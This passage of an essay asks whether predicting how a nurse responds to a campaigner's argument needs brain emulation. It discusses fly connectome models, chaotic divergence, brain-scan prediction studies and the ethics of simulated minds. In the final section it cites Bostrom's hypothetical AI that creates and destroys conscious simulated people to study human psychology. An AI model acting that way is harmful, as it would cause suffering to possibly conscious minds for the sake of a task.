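More virtual flies appeared in September, after the release of a map of about 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. People had them play video games, including one in which the player slices blocks in time to music. The creator of this demonstration said it worked only on the one track it had learned and made little use of what the fly saw (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). A model that fits the nurse's past answers but fails on a new argument has much the same weakness.

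### What a wiring map leaves out

A map of the nurse's neural connections would not be enough to predict how she responds to the point about paperwork. It would show which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how strongly each synapse acts, how long the signal takes or how easily each neuron fires. Shiu and colleagues used rough assumptions for these values in their model of the fly brain. They gave every neuron the same properties and set each connection's strength to its number of synapses times a constant, which they found by trial and error.

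This result is impressive, but the approach probably worked because flies' brains are wired in very similar ways and the wiring determines much of what they do, as Mineault explains. Learning matters far more in the mammalian cortex. The nurse learned her views on welfare, so a simulation that used rough guesses for the strength of her neural connections could lose exactly what distinguishes her from other people.

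Chemistry can change how a brain responds even when its wiring stays the same. Hungry fruit flies, for example, often choose cooler places than well-fed flies do. Dopamine, hormones and many other substances affect how neurons respond to each other, but electron microscope images show very little of this. Eon's simulated fly does not get hungry or learn.

The map also omits the nurse's brain activity at the time she hears the argument. She might hear it on a quiet afternoon or at the end of a night shift with two colleagues off sick. Her connections would be nearly identical both times, but her answer might differ.

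The worm *C. elegans* is a useful test of how much behaviour can be simulated from wiring alone, since it has only 302 neurons and researchers published the original map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, models reproduce only some of its behaviours.

### Why a perfect copy would drift away

Even if researchers had all the missing information and made a perfect copy of the nurse's brain, the copy and the nurse would start to differ almost at once. She would go to work, talk to patients and perhaps read about a basic income, while the copy would have other experiences or none. To predict what she will think next month, researchers would also have to give the copy the same experiences she has until then.

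An emulation and the original person would diverge even if they had identical experiences. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a system of just three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences grow. A difference of one part in a million that doubled every second would be as large as the quantity itself in about 20 seconds. Brains also contain random noise. Even genetically identical flies develop individual habits, such as a preference for turning left, that last for days. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore count an emulation as successful if it stays within the range of what the original might have done.

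This means that running a perfect copy once can predict a person's response less accurately than a simple rule. Suppose the nurse is undecided, and random fluctuations in her brain give her an 80% chance of accepting the argument and a 20% chance of rejecting it. A perfect copy with its own random fluctuations has the same chances, so if the campaigner runs it once, its answer will match hers only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Always predicting that she will accept would be right 80% of the time.

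The campaigner can also reach 80% with the copy, but only by running it many times from the same starting point and predicting its most common answer. This is no more accurate than a statistical model that correctly identifies the more likely answer. A perfect copy is therefore most useful when no statistical model could estimate the probabilities.

### Brain scans without a copy

Some methods use brain data without copying a brain. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, covering about 67,000 neurons. They used data from eight mice to train a shared core, then kept it fixed for a new mouse and trained only the parts that connect it to that mouse's neurons. The resulting model predicted neurons' responses to new films more accurately than a network trained on one mouse alone. The same approach might suit people, with a large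 model of what brains share and a small correction for each person, but nobody can record thousands of neurons in every person whose responses they want to predict.

Scanning from outside the skull is more practical, but each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Lu and colleagues fitted their human-sized model to such scans. When they trained it to predict how participants would rate emotional images, its predictions correlated at 0.655 with the actual ratings. The reported p-value of 0.006 implies that this correlation was calculated from only about 16 data points.

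In 2010, Emily Falk and colleagues used brain scans to predict directly how much messages about sunscreen would change people's behaviour. They scanned 20 people receiving the messages, asked about their attitudes and intentions, and checked a week later how much their sunscreen use had changed. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in thinking about oneself, explained 23% of the differences in behaviour change beyond what people's own reports explained. The scans therefore seem to have picked up information that the participants did not or could not report.

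In a 2012 study, Falk and two colleagues showed smokers adverts from three campaigns for a telephone helpline. Ranking the campaigns by the smokers' brain activity gave the same order as ranking them by the increase in calls, while the smokers' own ratings put the most successful campaign last. However, a random ranking of three campaigns has a one-in-six chance of being correct.

These studies are small, and differences between people's scans are not very repeatable. Elliott and colleagues combined 90 experiments in 2020 and found an average reliability of about 0.4 for brain activity during common tasks.

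The bigger obstacle is that Falk's method measures a person's reaction while they receive the message. The campaigner would have to use his argument on the nurse before he could predict whether it would work. The method is better suited to testing adverts on 30 volunteers before releasing them more widely.

### When a shortcut should be enough

Whether prediction needs an emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. In a system with scale separation, small details barely affect large-scale behaviour except through a few summary quantities. An engineer can predict a laser's light without following its atoms, and a programmer can predict a computer's output without calculating the currents in its chips. Turbulent water lacks this separation. Its small eddies keep changing the large ones, so a forecast that leaves out the small ones will be inaccurate.

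Some evidence suggests that minds are more like the water. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision about what it sensed. A long-forgotten incident might likewise affect how the nurse hears a particular word. Stephen Wolfram has argued that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to run every step. If the nurse's reasoning is like this, no summary of her could replace simulating the full process when an argument is unlike any she has heard.

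But irreducibility mainly concerns exact outcomes. Anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January without being able to forecast the weather on a given day next year. The campaigner needs to know roughly how likely the nurse is to move a few points, which doesn't require predicting her exact words or the firing of each neuron. Many different brain states lead to the same answer on a survey. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares language models with aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers and muscles.

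For familiar questions, such as those in the interview study, simpler methods already predict people's answers almost as accurately as people repeat them when asked again. An emulation could therefore improve these predictions only a little.

People may predict each other by a kind of simulation. In the 1980s, the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman proposed that we imagine ourselves in another person's place and let our own minds work out what we would do. This takes little effort because one human brain is already a good approximation of another. The method should fail where the two people differ, and our tendency to overestimate how many others share our opinions looks like such a failure.

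Zanichelli and colleagues are right that a diary contains far too little to reconstruct its author's brain, but that does not settle how much of the brain a prediction needs. The interview twins, for instance, did more than look up answers in their records. If an unrecorded memory matters to the nurse's response, the campaigner can ask her about it.

A shortcut should therefore be enough when the new argument resembles ones that she or similar people have already heard, or when a few questions would reveal her reasons. The case for emulation is strongest when her response depends on an unusual combination of memories and feelings that she could not describe if asked. It is unclear how common such cases are. Researchers could find out by recording thousands of reactions to many arguments, which would be far easier than copying a brain.

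### Could the copy suffer?

A sufficiently detailed copy of the nurse might have experiences of its own. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called harm to minds inside a computer "mind crime". One of his examples is an AI that creates vast numbers of conscious simulated people to study human psychology, exposes them to various situations, and destroys them once it has learned enough. A campaigner who ran the copy 1,000 times with arguments meant to frighten it, to find its most common answer, would be doing something similar on a small scale. A table of survey percentages gives the same kind of prediction without creating a mind that could be harmed.

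Philosophers disagree about whether any program could be conscious. John Searle argued that simulating a brain doesn't produce a mind, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Others hold that consciousness depends on the pattern of activity, whether it runs in neurons or on chips. Since the question may stay open for a long time, Sandberg proposed in 2014 that researchers should assume an emulation can have the same experiences as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse, for example, would get the same care as a living one.

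Andregg said that Eon believes the simulated fly is conscious in a limited way, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), but Mineault flatly denies that virtual fly brains are conscious. The simulation lacks hunger, learning and chemistry, which makes Andregg's claim hard to believe, but no accepted test could settle the question.

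Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested in 2008 that anyone who wants to predict people in great detail should first find a test that can show some programs are definitely not persons. The test could wrongly reject many harmless programs, as long as no program that was a person ever passed. A campaigner could then use any model that passed, however accurate it was. Nobody has yet produced such a test.
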